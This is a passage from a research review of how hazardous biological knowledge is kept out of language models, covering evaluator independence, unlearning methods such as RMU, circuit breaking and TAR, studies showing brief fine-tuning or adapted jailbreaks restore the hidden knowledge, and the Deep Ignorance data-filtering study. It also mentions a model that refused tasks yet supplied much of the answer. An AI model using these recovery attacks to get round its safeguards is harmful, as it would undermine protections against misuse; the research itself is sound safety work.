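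The published reports give little reason to think that this has made SecureBio lenient. Its GPT-5.5 assessment describes cases in which the model declined a task and then supplied much of the answer anyway. In its tests of GPT-5.6 Sol after release, the model refused 66% of high-risk biological prompts, while the best models refuse more than 90%. Both findings are unfavorable to OpenAI. The evidence is incomplete, though, because readers can't tell from a published report whether SecureBio dropped a test or toned down a sentence before publication.

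The Center for AI Safety has been less careful about disclosure. Its newsletter on the VCT announced that xAI had added safeguards because of the paper, but did not mention that the Center's director advised xAI. The newsletter also described the company's response generously. According to Chow, xAI had published a framework that said it would "potentially utilize" certain safeguards and pledged to protect future versions of its Grok models. Three months later, Fortune (2025) covered criticism of xAI for the lack of safety reporting on Grok 4. One critic was Samuel Marks, who had co-written the WMDP paper and by then worked at Anthropic, an xAI competitor.

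Hendrycks's role was public, and nothing in the episode suggests that he or his colleagues adjusted the VCT to suit xAI. But the episode shows how a reader could take a favorable account of a company as independent when the organization behind it was connected to that company.

Another risk applies particularly to hazardous-knowledge removal, because SecureBio both supplies topic lists for filtering and tests the finished models. It also wrote BioTIER, a set of 542 prompts designed to guide the filtering of pretraining data and refusals. A topic that its specialists overlook could be missing from both the filter and the test, as with the shared WMDP papers. This concern is theoretical so far, but outsiders would struggle to detect the problem because they don't know which developers used which lists.

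Public release is the best protection against such blind spots. Anyone can read the WMDP questions, dispute them or run them on another model. Fewer people can check the VCT, which the Frontier Model Forum says is available to safety teams, regulators and academic researchers. Restricting access makes misuse less likely and helps keep the questions out of training data, but it also limits outside scrutiny. SecureBio withholds some questions from everyone, including developers, and compares scores on these with scores on the rest to look for signs that a company has trained on the test.

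Outside experts also offer some protection, since the VCT's questions drew on the experience of dozens of virologists, which left developers little room to shape individual questions. But SecureBio and the Center still decided what kind of knowledge the test should cover, and outside experts can't correct for subjects they aren't asked about.

SecureBio's rules address the financial concern more directly by forbidding any payment that depends on the results and requiring SecureBio to disclose in every public report whether a developer paid. Developers see a report before publication and can identify confidential business information, but they can't remove findings just for looking bad. The rules are sensible, though SecureBio has to enforce them itself.

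The most practical reply is that few others could do the work. Writing such tests takes specialists in both biology and AI, money, and access to unreleased models. The DeepLearning.AI article *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* described SecureBio's tests as the only independent results available for GPT-5.6, after another evaluator's assessment proved inconclusive. There are some alternatives, though. The Irish Times' *One screw-up ... and we will destroy any remaining trust* names Red Queen Bio as another outside evaluator, and Ho and Berg list UK AISI, its American counterpart and the research organization RAND. The field is small enough that Donoughe and Jasper Götting, who both worked on the VCT, gave feedback on Ho and Berg's review.

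Ho and Berg still trust outside evaluators more than developers, who have an incentive to test or report too little. In mid-2025 they found no public information on whether xAI, Mistral, Alibaba or DeepSeek had tested their models for biological risk. Tom Inglesby of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security told Chow that the law should require an evaluation before release, because companies that avoid the expense currently face no penalty. If such a law guaranteed evaluators access, it could also make them less dependent on developers' goodwill. SecureBio's European contract reduces that dependence somewhat, since it brings the VCT into the Commission's own assessments and gives SecureBio a customer that doesn't sell AI models.

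## University groups that tested whether unlearning removes knowledge

University researchers began testing RMU within months of its release in March 2024. The WMDP consortium had published its questions, its biology papers and an edited model, so even a small team could check whether the hazardous knowledge was gone. Groups at ETH Zurich, Princeton, Harvard, MIT and the University of Maryland did so, often with colleagues at Google, Anthropic or UK AISI. They broadly agreed that the edited models did badly on the WMDP questions but still held most of the knowledge, which took little effort to recover.

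In the same year, people close to the consortium proposed two stronger safeguards, circuit breaking and tamper-resistant training. Outside researchers tested both and found serious weaknesses.

### What would count as removal

Aghyad Deeb of Harvard and MATS worked with Fabien Roger, who did the research at the nonprofit Redwood Research and gave Anthropic as his affiliation. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, start from a strict definition of removal. Their example is the founding of the World Health Organization in 1948. Imagine a world in which the year was 1949, and a model that learned this and then went through unlearning. If the method really removes the fact, the final weights should look the same in both worlds, apart from the randomness of training, and nobody could work out the year from them. In symbols,

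I(U(θ); Y) = 0

Here θ is the model's weights after the original training, U is the unlearning method, Y is the right answer to the question, and I is mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. The definition works only for facts that nobody could guess from general knowledge.

Nobody can calculate this for a real model, so Deeb and Roger devised a practical substitute. They made a model unlearn a large set of unrelated facts, taught it some of them again, and checked whether the others came back. Learning the date of one event doesn't tell anyone the date of another, so any fact that returned must have been in the weights all along. Someone who claims to have forgotten all her French, but remembers hundreds of words after relearning twenty, had not lost them. The measure is

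recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after reteaching ÷ accuracy of the original model after the same reteaching

with both accuracies taken on the facts that the researchers did not reteach.

The researchers compared three unlearning methods, including RMU, mostly on Meta's Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters. They tested facts from four collections: dates of twentieth-century events, academic exam questions, a version of WMDP without overlapping questions, and invented birthdays. The recovery rate was at least 88% for everything the model had learned in pretraining. Even when they strengthened RMU on the historical dates until the model's accuracy on knowledge it should have kept fell to 25%, they could still recover the "forgotten" dates.

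The invented birthdays were an exception. The researchers first had to add them by fine-tuning, and two of the three methods then brought the recovery rate below 35%, while RMU's stayed high. Deeb and Roger suspect this happened because fine-tuning is shallow, as Jain and colleagues had described. This is a problem for the many unlearning studies that use fictional facts, because a method can seem to remove those facts thoroughly but have little effect on knowledge from pretraining, which is where hazardous knowledge comes from.

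A high recovery rate on this test shows that a method hid the knowledge, but a low rate doesn't prove that the method removed it, because a model could in principle hide each fact separately. The test also requires facts that provide no information about each other, so it can't easily measure a skill such as programming.

### Unlearning compared with refusal

Supporters of unlearning had presented it as safer than refusal. In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) at ETH Zurich and Princeton examined whether the two differ much when someone tries to get around them. They compared three versions of Zephyr-7B, the smallest model in the WMDP study. The first was the consortium's RMU version. The researchers made the second with negative preference optimization (NPO), a general-purpose unlearning method, and trained the third to refuse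 questions on the WMDP topics.

The original model scored 64.4% on the biology questions, and all three unlearned versions scored below 30%. The researchers then tried five ways to recover the knowledge. The most successful one raised the RMU model's score to 64.7%, so unlearning had not measurably removed the knowledge these questions tested.

Further training on just ten examples unrelated to the hazardous material recovered most of the knowledge. The RMU model's score rose back to 61.6%, the refusing model's to 57.0% and the NPO model's to 52.7%. The knowledge was therefore easier to recover after RMU than after ordinary refusal training. The NPO model recovered the least, but NPO had lowered its score on the general exam MMLU by six points, compared with one point for RMU. With 1,000 examples, all three models recovered fully.

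These results also weaken two of the consortium's own checks. Li and colleagues had found that a probe could not read the answers from RMU's internal activations. Łucki and colleagues found much the same with a different technique, though the refusing model was considerably easier to read. Since the RMU model still had the knowledge, a failed probe is weak evidence of removal. The consortium had also reported that an automated jailbreak got only gibberish from RMU. After Łucki and colleagues adapted that attack to RMU, the score rose from 29.9% to 53.9%.

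The Zurich and Princeton researchers had full access to the model, whereas the consortium had assumed a company that keeps its weights private. Recovering a model's test score also doesn't necessarily restore its usefulness as an assistant. Under the adapted jailbreak, the model could pick many of the correct multiple-choice answers, but its written answers were often wrong and overconfident.

### Circuit breaking

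Andy Zou, Long Phan and others connected with Carnegie Mellon, the Center for AI Safety and the company Gray Swan introduced circuit breaking in 2024. Like RMU, it came out of representation engineering and works on a model's activations. They originally designed it to stop jailbreaks, but researchers have since also used it for unlearning.

The developer collects examples of harmful text and of ordinary text, and keeps a frozen copy of the original model for comparison. Training then adjusts a second copy. On ordinary text, its activations should stay as they were. On harmful text, they should have nothing in common with the original ones. The usual measure of this is the cosine similarity

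cos(M_new(x), M_old(x))

with the same symbols for activations as in RMU's formula. The similarity is 1 when the two point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Training pushes it toward 0 for harmful text. RMU, by contrast, sends all hazardous text toward a single random direction. A model with circuit breaking that starts on a harmful answer loses its thread, whatever prompt led it there, much as an electrical breaker cuts the current whatever caused the overload. The technical name is representation rerouting.

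Łucki and colleagues considered circuit breaking's approach more promising than RMU's noise. It also does little damage, since Llama 3 scored 8.0 out of 10 on a conversation test with circuit breaking and 8.1 without it. However, fine-tuning defeats it. In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a model with circuit breaking and one with ordinary refusal training to remove their safeguards. Jailbreaks then succeeded 84.8% of the time against the first and 72.5% of the time against the second. This was hardly an outside test, because six people, including Zou and Dan Hendrycks, worked on both circuit breaking and the paper's tamper-resistant method, so some of circuit breaking's designers published its main weakness.

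### Tamper-resistant training

The same paper proposed a remedy, Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR). Rishub Tamirisa, one of its two lead authors, did part of the work as an intern at the Center for AI Safety. The other, Bhrugu Bharathi, was at the University of California, San Diego. Hendrycks and Mantas Mazeika advised the project, and the Center supplied much of the computing power.

TAR has two phases. The first installs an ordinary safeguard, which doesn't need to be robust. For hazardous knowledge, the team trained the model to turn its activations for dangerous text into random noise, with a different random direction for each word fragment. The second phase works like a series of fire drills:

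1. The training program copies the model and fine-tunes the copy as an attacker would, for 64 steps.
2. It measures, at several points during this rehearsed attack, how well the copy can predict hazardous text.
3. It adjusts the original model so that the next rehearsal will go worse for the attacker, while keeping the model's behavior on ordinary text as close as possible to what it was.

The team repeated this cycle 750 times. Written as a formula, training looks for the weights θ that minimize

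λ_TR · average over rehearsed attacks of L_TR(attack(θ)) + λ_retain · L_retain(θ)

This has the same form as the unlearning formula that Li and colleagues used, except that L_TR is computed on the model after an attack. The two λs serve the same purpose as α.

TAR's results depended heavily on the choice of L_TR, the tamper-resistance loss. When the researchers trained the model to make the attacker's prediction errors as large as possible, it learned to produce enormous errors for the first few steps of an attack and then stopped resisting. They had more success with entropy, a measure of how evenly a model spreads probability across its predictions. TAR rewards a model that, even after an attack, treats every possible next word fragment as about equally likely.

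TAR lowered Llama 3's biology score from 70.5% to 28.1%. Tamirisa and colleagues then ran 26 fine-tuning attacks, most of them 500 steps long, after which the score averaged 35.2%, compared with 64.9% for RMU. TAR's averages in chemistry and cybersecurity stayed below 29%.

The method reduced accuracy on unrelated subjects by an average of 10.6 points across the three fields, whereas RMU reduced it by less than two points in each. A developer can preserve more of this accuracy by lowering λ_TR, but this weakens protection. With a lower λ_TR, the biology version answered 62.5% of questions on unrelated subjects correctly, instead of 54.7%, and its score after attacks averaged 39.9%.

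The designers also checked whether people could still adapt a protected model to harmless purposes. Fine-tuning on economics raised its economics score by five points and hardly changed its biology score. But TAR resists attacks by making the model perform badly at everything, and this could also affect a user whose data happened to include some hazardous text.

TAR seems to resist an attack better if its designers included something similar in training. One type of attack broke an early version, restoring the biology score to 58.7%. After the team added that type of attack to training, it restored the score to only 29.7%. The team took this as a sign that they could patch weaknesses one at a time, but it is also a reason to worry about attacks that nobody has trained against.

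### The Princeton retest and the designers' reply

In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) at Princeton and Google wanted to know how much small details of a test could change its result. They tested TAR's public model and another defense, Representation Noising (RepNoise), which Domenic Rosati and colleagues had developed to keep models from answering harmful questions. Three of the team, Boyi Wei, Yangsibo Huang and Peter Henderson, had also worked on the study with ETH Zurich. Two of the Google members, Nicholas Carlini and Milad Nasr, had helped Zou devise the automated jailbreak of 2023.

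The Princeton group began by repeating three of the designers' own attacks on TAR, five times each, with different random choices during training. The designers had reported that two of these attacks failed completely and that the third restored the biology score to about 45%. In the new runs, each attack restored the score to more than 60% at least once. The designers' results fell within the range of the new runs, so they were real but lucky. RepNoise had the same problem. In some settings, the worst of five runs left the model about as harmful as one without the defense.

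An early version of the TAR model scored at chance on the standard test of biology questions. Without any tampering, the same model scored above 45% when the researchers read its full answers and changed how they presented the questions. Further training on the retain set also restored much of the biology knowledge. Qi and colleagues conclude that neither defense should be described as removing information.

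Qi and colleagues also objected to TAR's averages. In the first release of the TAR paper, 20 of the 28 attacks on the biology model were variations on one approach, while the most effective method accounted for only two. An attacker would pick the method that works, so the average is a poor measure of security. Qi and colleagues suggest that designers make narrower, better-defined claims, as makers of burglary-resistant safes do. One common rating certifies only that a safe withstands an expert with a limited set of tools for 15 minutes.

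Tamirisa and colleagues responded in a revised version of their paper. They reported that their retain set had mistakenly included a good deal of hazardous material, which explained why it mattered how questions were asked. That weakness disappeared after they cleaned the data and trained new models, which the Princeton group confirmed. They also traced the lucky results to a software fault that ignored their random settings, so the test attacks presented data only in orders already used in training. With the fault corrected, TAR's protection was consistent up to 500 steps but unreliable after 1,000.

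TAR's designers accordingly reduced their claims, from resistance to attacks of up to 5,000 steps in the first release to hundreds of steps in the revision. They also acknowledged that TAR is less reliable against some common kinds of fine-tuning, which they expect later work to fix. The exchange was friendly, and each team thanked members of the other in its paper. But Qi and colleagues found that the exchange had left the cleaned-up model far too sensitive to harmless biology questions, a fault it did not have before.

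### Eight methods side by side

The largest of these comparisons, *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025), involved researchers from Maryland, MIT, Northeastern, Toronto, Dalhousie and other universities, along with Robert Kirk and Yarin Gal of UK AISI. They applied eight unlearning methods to the same Llama 3 model and saved versions with several strengths of unlearning for each method. Including the public TAR model, they had 65 models, and they tried 11 attacks on each. Five attacks used only prompts, and six changed the model's weights or activations.

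To rank the methods, they combined what a model lost in hazardous knowledge with what it lost in usefulness:

unlearning score = (fall in biology score − fall in usefulness) ÷ (original biology score − score from guessing)

The table shows the best version of each method. A perfect method would score 1, and the untouched model scores 0. Half of the usefulness measure comes from a test of written conversation and half from two multiple-choice exams. Biology scores are percentages.

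| Method | Biology after unlearning | After the best prompt attack | After the best tampering attack | Conversation (out of 10) | Unlearning score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 70 | 75 | 71 | 7.8 | 0.00 |
| Gradient difference | 25 | 27 | 67 | 1.3 | 0.17 |
| RMU | 26 | 34 | 57 | 6.8 | 0.84 |
| RMU with latent adversarial training | 32 | 39 | 64 | 7.1 | 0.73 |
| RepNoise | 29 | 30 | 65 | 7.1 | 0.78 |
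| Erasure of Language Memory | 24 | 38 | 71 | 7.6 | 0.95 |
| Circuit breaking | 26 | 28 | 66 | 7.6 | 0.96 |
| TAR | 28 | 29 | 36 | 1.2 | 0.09 |
| PullBack & proJect | 31 | 32 | 64 | 7.8 | 0.85 |

Circuit breaking performed best, and the best prompt attack gained only two points against it. That is a good result for a company that keeps its weights private, but the method offers almost no protection for an open-weight model, because tampering raised the score back to 66%. Tampering undid more than 30 points of the reduction for every method that left a model usable. No fine-tuning attack took more than 16 steps, and a single step added over 25 points for six of the eight methods.

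TAR was the only method to withstand most of the fine-tuning, but Che and colleagues call this unremarkable because the model could barely write a fluent sentence. Its biology score fell by 42 points and its usefulness by 38, which leaves an unlearning score of 0.09. TAR's designers had tested the knowledge-restricted versions with multiple-choice exams, where a model only has to choose a letter, which probably explains why they described the loss of ability as moderate.

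Several of the people who ran this comparison had worked on methods it tested. Rosati had developed RepNoise, Rohit Gandikota had developed Erasure of Language Memory, and Stephen Casper had worked on latent adversarial training. There is little sign of favoritism, since all three methods failed and the highest-scoring method came from outside the group. The Center for AI Safety, which had helped create RMU, circuit breaking and TAR, provided computing power for the study.

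UK AISI contributed a private attack that used only prompts. Kirk and Gal's side knew how it worked but the university authors did not, so nobody could tune the other tests to match it. Fine-tuning recovered at least as much knowledge as this attack on 60 of the 65 models, and at least as much as the best of the five public prompt attacks on 64. Tampering tests such as fine-tuning are therefore useful for closed models too, because they give a cautious estimate of what a clever prompt, perhaps one not yet invented, might extract. However, all 65 models descend from one small Llama model, and others may behave differently.

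### The two position papers

While these experiments were under way, two groups argued that the limits of unlearning go beyond weak methods. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues wrote *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024) for policymakers as well as researchers. Their affiliations include Google DeepMind, Microsoft Research, Stanford, Cornell and the Center for Democracy & Technology. Barez, Fu and colleagues focused on dangerous knowledge in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2025). Casper, Kirk and Gal worked on both this paper and the comparison of eight methods.

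The university groups argue, among other things, that a method may suppress knowledge without deleting it, and the experiments support this. The word "unlearning" is used both for removing information from a model and for keeping it out of the model's answers. A policymaker who hears that a model has unlearned something will probably assume the information has been removed, when the developer may only have kept it out of the answers.

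The other argument would hold even if deletion worked perfectly. A model can rebuild hazardous knowledge from ordinary, harmless chemistry and biology, just as a good mathematician can prove an unfamiliar theorem from standard axioms. If a developer deletes only the dangerous conclusions, the model can work them out again. Deleting the underlying chemistry and biology as well would ruin the model for doctors and researchers.

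Some facts follow from general principles, and models that reason better will derive more of them. Others come only from experience, like the practical laboratory know-how covered by the Virology Capabilities Test, and can't reliably be derived from a textbook. None of the four experimental studies shows how much removed knowledge a model could derive, because all of them measured knowledge that was still in the weights. Deeb and Roger deliberately used facts that a model could not work out for itself.

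Deeb and Roger concede that safety may not require deleting knowledge if a method makes it hard enough to reach. Qi and colleagues similarly allow that a modest safeguard could be worth having, for instance if it survives harmless fine-tuning by ordinary users. In 2024 and 2025, however, a handful of training steps was often enough to recover the knowledge.

### What later work has changed

Later studies have mostly confirmed this. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) reports that defenses against fine-tuning are still easy to defeat. TAR's designers considered only fine-tuning, but *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* (International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026) argues that even a defense that withstood it would be incomplete, because people who run a model on their own computers can manipulate its prompts or internal signals without changing its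 weights, using far fewer resources.

Newer methods have also revived the confusion between deleting knowledge and suppressing it. *K-Bench* (2026) compares 13 unlearning methods, some of which do not change the model's weights and intervene only while it is running. These methods preserve the model's general abilities but may leave the knowledge intact. Łucki and colleagues excluded one such method from their 2024 study because they did not consider it unlearning.

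Some researchers have responded by combining unlearning with other techniques. O'Brien and colleagues added circuit breaking to data filtering, and another group followed unlearning with distillation, training a new model on the unlearned model's outputs.

The division between people who build defenses and people who break them has become less sharp. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., March 2026) sets out what remains unsolved for open-weight models. Its authors include Casper, Kirk and Henderson, who had tested the defenses, and Hendrycks and Zico Kolter, who had helped design circuit breaking.

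## Deep Ignorance, a joint study by EleutherAI, UK AISI and Oxford

The university tests showed that a little further training restores most of the knowledge that unlearning hides. *Deep Ignorance*, published in August 2025, tested the simpler idea of keeping hazardous material out of a model's training data. EleutherAI, UK AISI and the University of Oxford trained several language models from scratch, one on ordinary web text and the others on the same text with most of the documents on dangerous biology removed. The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing knowledge.

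### Three partners and their reasons

EleutherAI had the most direct interest in the result, since it releases open-weight models and values them for privacy, wide access and independent research. O'Brien and colleagues complain that other researchers have mostly tried to apply safeguards designed for closed models to open ones. EleutherAI wanted a method based on the needs of people who build and share open models. Releasing these models without safeguards that still work after release becomes harder to defend as they approach the capabilities of the strongest closed models.

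The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the study's government partner, points out that the lack of oversight over open-weight models makes it hard to give strong assurances about what these models will do.

Yarin Gal, the senior author at Oxford, called safeguarding open-weight models a "massive challenge" in the University of Oxford's *Study finds filtered data stops openly-available AI models from performing dangerous tasks*. He asked how researchers could build models for everyone without raising the risk of misuse.

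The paper has ten authors, and its contribution statement describes their roles. Stella Biderman of EleutherAI had the original idea. Kyle O'Brien led the filtering and pretraining and worked out how to measure proxy knowledge more reliably. Stephen Casper led the attacks and prepared the rival safeguards. Biderman, Gal and Geoffrey Irving advised, and the other five authors helped with technical work, logistics and writing. Jai Patel, who is not an author, coordinated the work between EleutherAI and UK AISI.

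Casper was therefore attacking models that his co-authors had built. But he had helped develop latent adversarial training, one of the rival safeguards in the study, so he had no obvious reason to favor the filter.

### Building the filter

The team used material from WMDP as examples of what to remove. WMDP's biology collection has 24,453 papers with proxy knowledge and 66,360 on general biology, all from PubMed, a database of biomedical literature. The team used 15,231 of the proxy papers to build the filter and the rest to adjust and test it.

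The filter starts with a list of keywords. The team used Meta's Llama 3.3 model to extract technical terms that rarely appear in ordinary text from each of the 15,231 papers and then, in a second pass, to keep only those relevant to biological risk. The team dropped any term that was too common in the general biology papers, which left 6,178 terms. A document that contains at least two of these terms is suspect. Searching for words takes little computing power and runs on ordinary processors, and about 90% of documents passed this stage.

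A list like this flags a lot of harmless text, because terms such as "bioinformatics", "inactivated vaccine" and "microcephaly" often appear in ordinary medical writing. When the team tested it on a mixture of papers and web pages, it flagged 98% of the documents that contained proxy knowledge, but only 44% of the documents it flagged contained any.

In the second stage, a classifier selects which flagged documents to remove. The team used ModernBERT-Large, a small language model for sorting text rather than writing it, and trained it on 198,184 labeled documents. About a third of these contained proxy knowledge.

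The WMDP collection consists almost entirely of scientific papers, but the web also has lectures, news articles and exam questions on the same subjects. A classifier trained only on papers might miss these, so the team had a language model rewrite papers in these other forms. The team also added tens of thousands of web documents that the keyword list had flagged and Llama had labeled. Texts on cybersecurity, law, economics and other subjects served as further examples of what to keep.

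The classifier scores each part of a document from 0 to 1, and the team removed the whole document if any part scored above 0.0105. This threshold is very low, so the team removed even documents that scored as only slightly suspicious. For comparison, the team also trained an "extra weak" version with a threshold of 0.5, which removed less than 1% of the documents in the main stage of training.

Running both stages on all the training data added 0.83% to the computing needed to train one model. Llama models used about two-thirds of that addition to label and rewrite documents. A developer would need to do this preparation only once, and the percentage added might be smaller for a larger model, which takes much more computing to train.

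### The strong and weak versions

The models trained first on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on 50 billion tokens of better material with more science, a phase called annealing. The team could filter the data for each phase differently.

For the strong filter, the team removed every document that the keyword list flagged, without using the classifier. This removed 8.42% of the documents in the first phase of training and 9.36% in the second. The weak filter was the same in the first phase, but in the second the team ran the flagged documents through the classifier and kept nearly half of them, removing only 4.96%. The two filters differ less than their names suggest, since both used the same method for ten-elevenths of the training.

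O'Brien and colleagues didn't measure the filter's accuracy on the actual training data, because that would have required labeling a great many documents. Instead, they looked at random samples of what it removed. Some were the expected biomedical papers, such as a study of patients with hepatitis B. Others were a Wikipedia article on a college basketball tournament that ended early because of COVID-19, a report on oil prices, and a programmer's question about protecting software from reverse engineering. The filter also removed some French translation exercises, possibly because the classifier was trained only on English text.

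The team says that its filters probably have high false-positive rates, which contradicts the Oxford press release's claim that the method removed "only the relevant materials". These mistakes did little damage, since the filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on general tests despite losing close to a tenth of their data. The team concluded that removing too little is a more common problem than removing too much.

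### Shortcuts in the WMDP questions

All the models have 6.9 billion parameters and were trained on 550 billion tokens. The team kept every setting the same except the data. They trained the filtered models twice on a small part of the text to make up for what the filter removed. It is therefore reasonable to attribute differences between the models to the filter, which is rarely possible with commercial models because their makers change many things at once.

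Before it could measure the result, the team had to deal with a fault in the standard test. Many of the WMDP biology questions can be answered correctly from the answer options alone. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. When the team showed three language models the answer options without the questions, the models scored between 50% and 55%.

All three models picked the right answer to 405 of the 1,273 questions from the answer options alone, far more than expected by chance. The unfiltered *Deep Ignorance* model scored 73% on those questions and 43% on the others. Some of the 405 may still be good questions, since a model that knows virology might recognize the one true statement among four. But a test that a model can partly pass without reading the questions is a poor way to show that knowledge has been removed.

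The team made two new versions of the test. One contains only the 868 questions that passed this check. The other is a cloze test of 1,076 questions, in which the researchers calculate the probability the model assigns to each answer separately and count the most likely one as its choice. Because the model isn't shown the options together, it has less room for tricks such as comparing their lengths, but the test can't include questions with answers like "all of the above".

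This fault also affects the earlier unlearning studies, most of which used the original questions. A model with no knowledge of the subject left could still score above 25%, so some of the knowledge that seemed to survive unlearning may have been skill at multiple-choice tests. The methods still fall short, though, because shortcuts that were available all along can't explain scores that recover by 30 points or more after a few training steps.

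The team also tested whether scores were low because filtering had removed text that resembles exam questions, leaving the models unfamiliar with the format. They trained the unfiltered model and the weakly filtered one on nearly 100,000 extra multiple-choice documents on other subjects. Both gained about two points on the biology questions, so unfamiliarity with the format did not explain the gap between them.

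### What the filter removed

The table gives the main scores as percentages. Guessing scores 25% on both biology tests. MMLU is the academic exam used in the earlier studies, and the general average combines it with tests of common sense and reading.

| Model | Biology, multiple choice | Biology, cloze | MMLU | General average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0 | 36.3 | 44.9 | 56.1 |
| Weak filter | 34.0 | 26.8 | 44.8 | 57.9 |
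| Strong filter | 35.4 | 24.4 | 43.2 | 55.5 |
| Unfiltered, with circuit breaking | 29.5 | 29.1 | 43.6 | 54.1 |
| Unfiltered, with circuit breaking and latent adversarial training | 27.4 | 24.4 | 42.7 | 56.4 |
| Weak filter, with circuit breaking and latent adversarial training | 30.0 | 23.9 | 43.5 | 58.0 |
| Strong filter, with circuit breaking and latent adversarial training | 27.8 | 24.0 | 42.1 | 56.6 |

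O'Brien and colleagues describe the best filters as bringing biology scores close to chance. This is true of the cloze test, where the strong filter left no advantage over guessing. On the multiple-choice test, however, the filtered models still scored nine or ten points above chance, and the weak filter removed only about half of the unfiltered model's advantage. The remaining advantage may come from shortcuts that the team's check missed, from general biology knowledge, or from hazardous documents that got through the filters.

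Filtering seems to have reduced performance very little outside biology. The weakly filtered model even has a higher general average than the unfiltered one, but the difference is probably not meaningful. Nearly all of it comes from a single test, in which the model guesses the last word of a passage, and the unfiltered model's score on that test fell by 16 points between the two phases of training.

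These scores alone give little reason to filter. Circuit breaking, which disrupts a model's processing of harmful text, did better on the multiple-choice questions, and a developer can add it to a finished model in far less time than it takes to train a new one.

### Trying to restore the knowledge

The filter's advantage appeared when the team trained the models further. They used the WMDP biology papers again and went through them twice, which took about 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. They repeated the process four times with two kinds of fine-tuning and averaged the results.

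The models with circuit breaking returned to the unfiltered model's level after a small amount of this training. The filtered models also improved but were still noticeably below that level at the end. Earlier tests had been much shorter. In the team's list of comparable studies, the longest run was 3,000 steps by Łucki and colleagues, and none of the others exceeded 1,600. Łucki and colleagues used one example per step, while the *Deep Ignorance* runs used 16.

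The team also trained the models on Wikipedia articles to simulate an ordinary user adapting one to a harmless purpose. Circuit breaking quickly stopped working, but the filtered models' biology scores didn't change. This is probably the most useful result for developers of open-weight models, since many users will fine-tune them for harmless purposes and should not restore dangerous knowledge by accident.

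An attack that manipulated the models' internal signals worked better against the filter. It raised the filtered models' scores considerably on the multiple-choice questions but not on the cloze test. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that this attack taught the models how to answer multiple-choice questions in general. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model made it more resistant to this attack and to prompts that contain worked examples.

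Casper told the University of Oxford that the filtered model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts". This overstates the results, because every filtered model learned some of the missing material when the team taught it. The press release's headline, which says that filtering stops models from "performing dangerous tasks", overstates them more, because the models can't follow instructions and were tested with exam questions about proxy knowledge, not tasks.

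### When the prompt contains the answer

A model that never learned a fact can still use it if the prompt contains it. To measure this effect, the team had Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the summaries of WMDP biology papers. The team tested each model twice, once with the questions alone and once with the relevant summary in the prompt.

The filtered models did little better than chance when answering from memory, but nearly as well as the unfiltered model when given the summary.

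Circuit breaking helped here because it disrupts the model's handling of the subject wherever the information comes from. The models that had it answered badly even when the prompt contained the answer. The combination gives a developer some protection against both problems, as long as nobody modifies the model. When the researchers trained the models further and also put a summary in the prompt, all of the safeguards failed, whether used alone or together.

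In 2025, O'Brien and colleagues played down this weakness in a footnote, reasoning that a person with a search tool could find the same documents without the model, so the model would add little. That was more convincing when most people used models to answer questions. By the autumn of 2026, one of the study's authors had written that the paper was too optimistic about filtering. AI agents now do long pieces of work unaided, and an agent that can read and apply a paper gives its user more than the paper does. The same author finds agents a great help even with things he knows how to do himself.

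The same weakness could be an advantage for a company with a closed model. The company could train one filtered model for everyone and connect it to a database of sensitive biology only when a trusted user asks. This would be simpler than the WMDP consortium's proposal to maintain separate models for the public and for approved users.

### An experiment with false documents

The team hoped to strengthen the filter by teaching the models false information. Researchers at Anthropic had reported earlier in 2025 that they could change a model's beliefs by training it on invented documents. If a model had learned a consistent set of false claims about pathogens, teaching it the correct information might take much longer.

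Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrote the WMDP biology papers in two versions. One replaced names, numbers and technical terms with wrong ones that a non-expert would not notice. The other was filled with irrelevant school biology until it was close to nonsense. The example in Claude's instructions describes the anthrax bacterium as a "nuclear, cellular, acidic, mitochondrial virus". The team mixed the rewritten papers into the second phase of training.

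This didn't work. The models learned the real material slightly more slowly, but only as measured by the multiple-choice test. On other measures, the false documents often raised filtered models' biology scores, the opposite of what the team wanted.

O'Brien and colleagues offer two possible reasons. First, even false papers contain the field's vocabulary, and a model that knows which words belong together may guess better on an exam. Second, Claude rewrote each paper separately, so the false claims in one may not have agreed with those in another, and the models had no consistent account to learn. A more careful attempt might avoid both problems, but it would require writing many thousands of false virology documents that agree with one another.

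### Knowledge and tendencies

Other research from 2025 seemed to contradict the study. Maini and colleagues and Li and colleagues (not the group behind WMDP) trained models on data without toxic and otherwise harmful text. Both groups found that, after the usual safety training, these models were sometimes easier to jailbreak than models that had seen such text. They suggested that a model has to understand harmful behavior to avoid it.

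O'Brien and colleagues think this explanation is right for tendencies but wrong for knowledge. Rudeness and a willingness to help with harmful requests are tendencies. They need no precise information, and a model can pick them up from almost any part of its training data or from a few examples in a prompt. How a particular virus enters a cell is knowledge, which a model can get only from the small number of documents that describe it. If those documents are missing, encouragement will not make the model state the fact correctly.

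The team tested the idea on two 1.7-billion-parameter models from Maini and colleagues. The model trained on filtered data was only slightly more resistant to harmful fine-tuning than the other, and considerably more vulnerable to prompts containing examples of harmful answers. Circuit breaking protected both models. Filtering therefore did little to make a model unwilling to give harmful answers, although in the team's own experiment it had kept models from learning hazardous knowledge.

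The distinction is plausible and fits the work of Lee and colleagues, who had suppressed abilities in much smaller models by controlling their training data. But the evidence comes from comparing projects that used different models, data and tests. Nobody in these studies removed both a tendency and a body of knowledge from the same model and compared the results. The 1.7-billion-parameter models are also small, and the team warns against assuming that large ones behave the same way.

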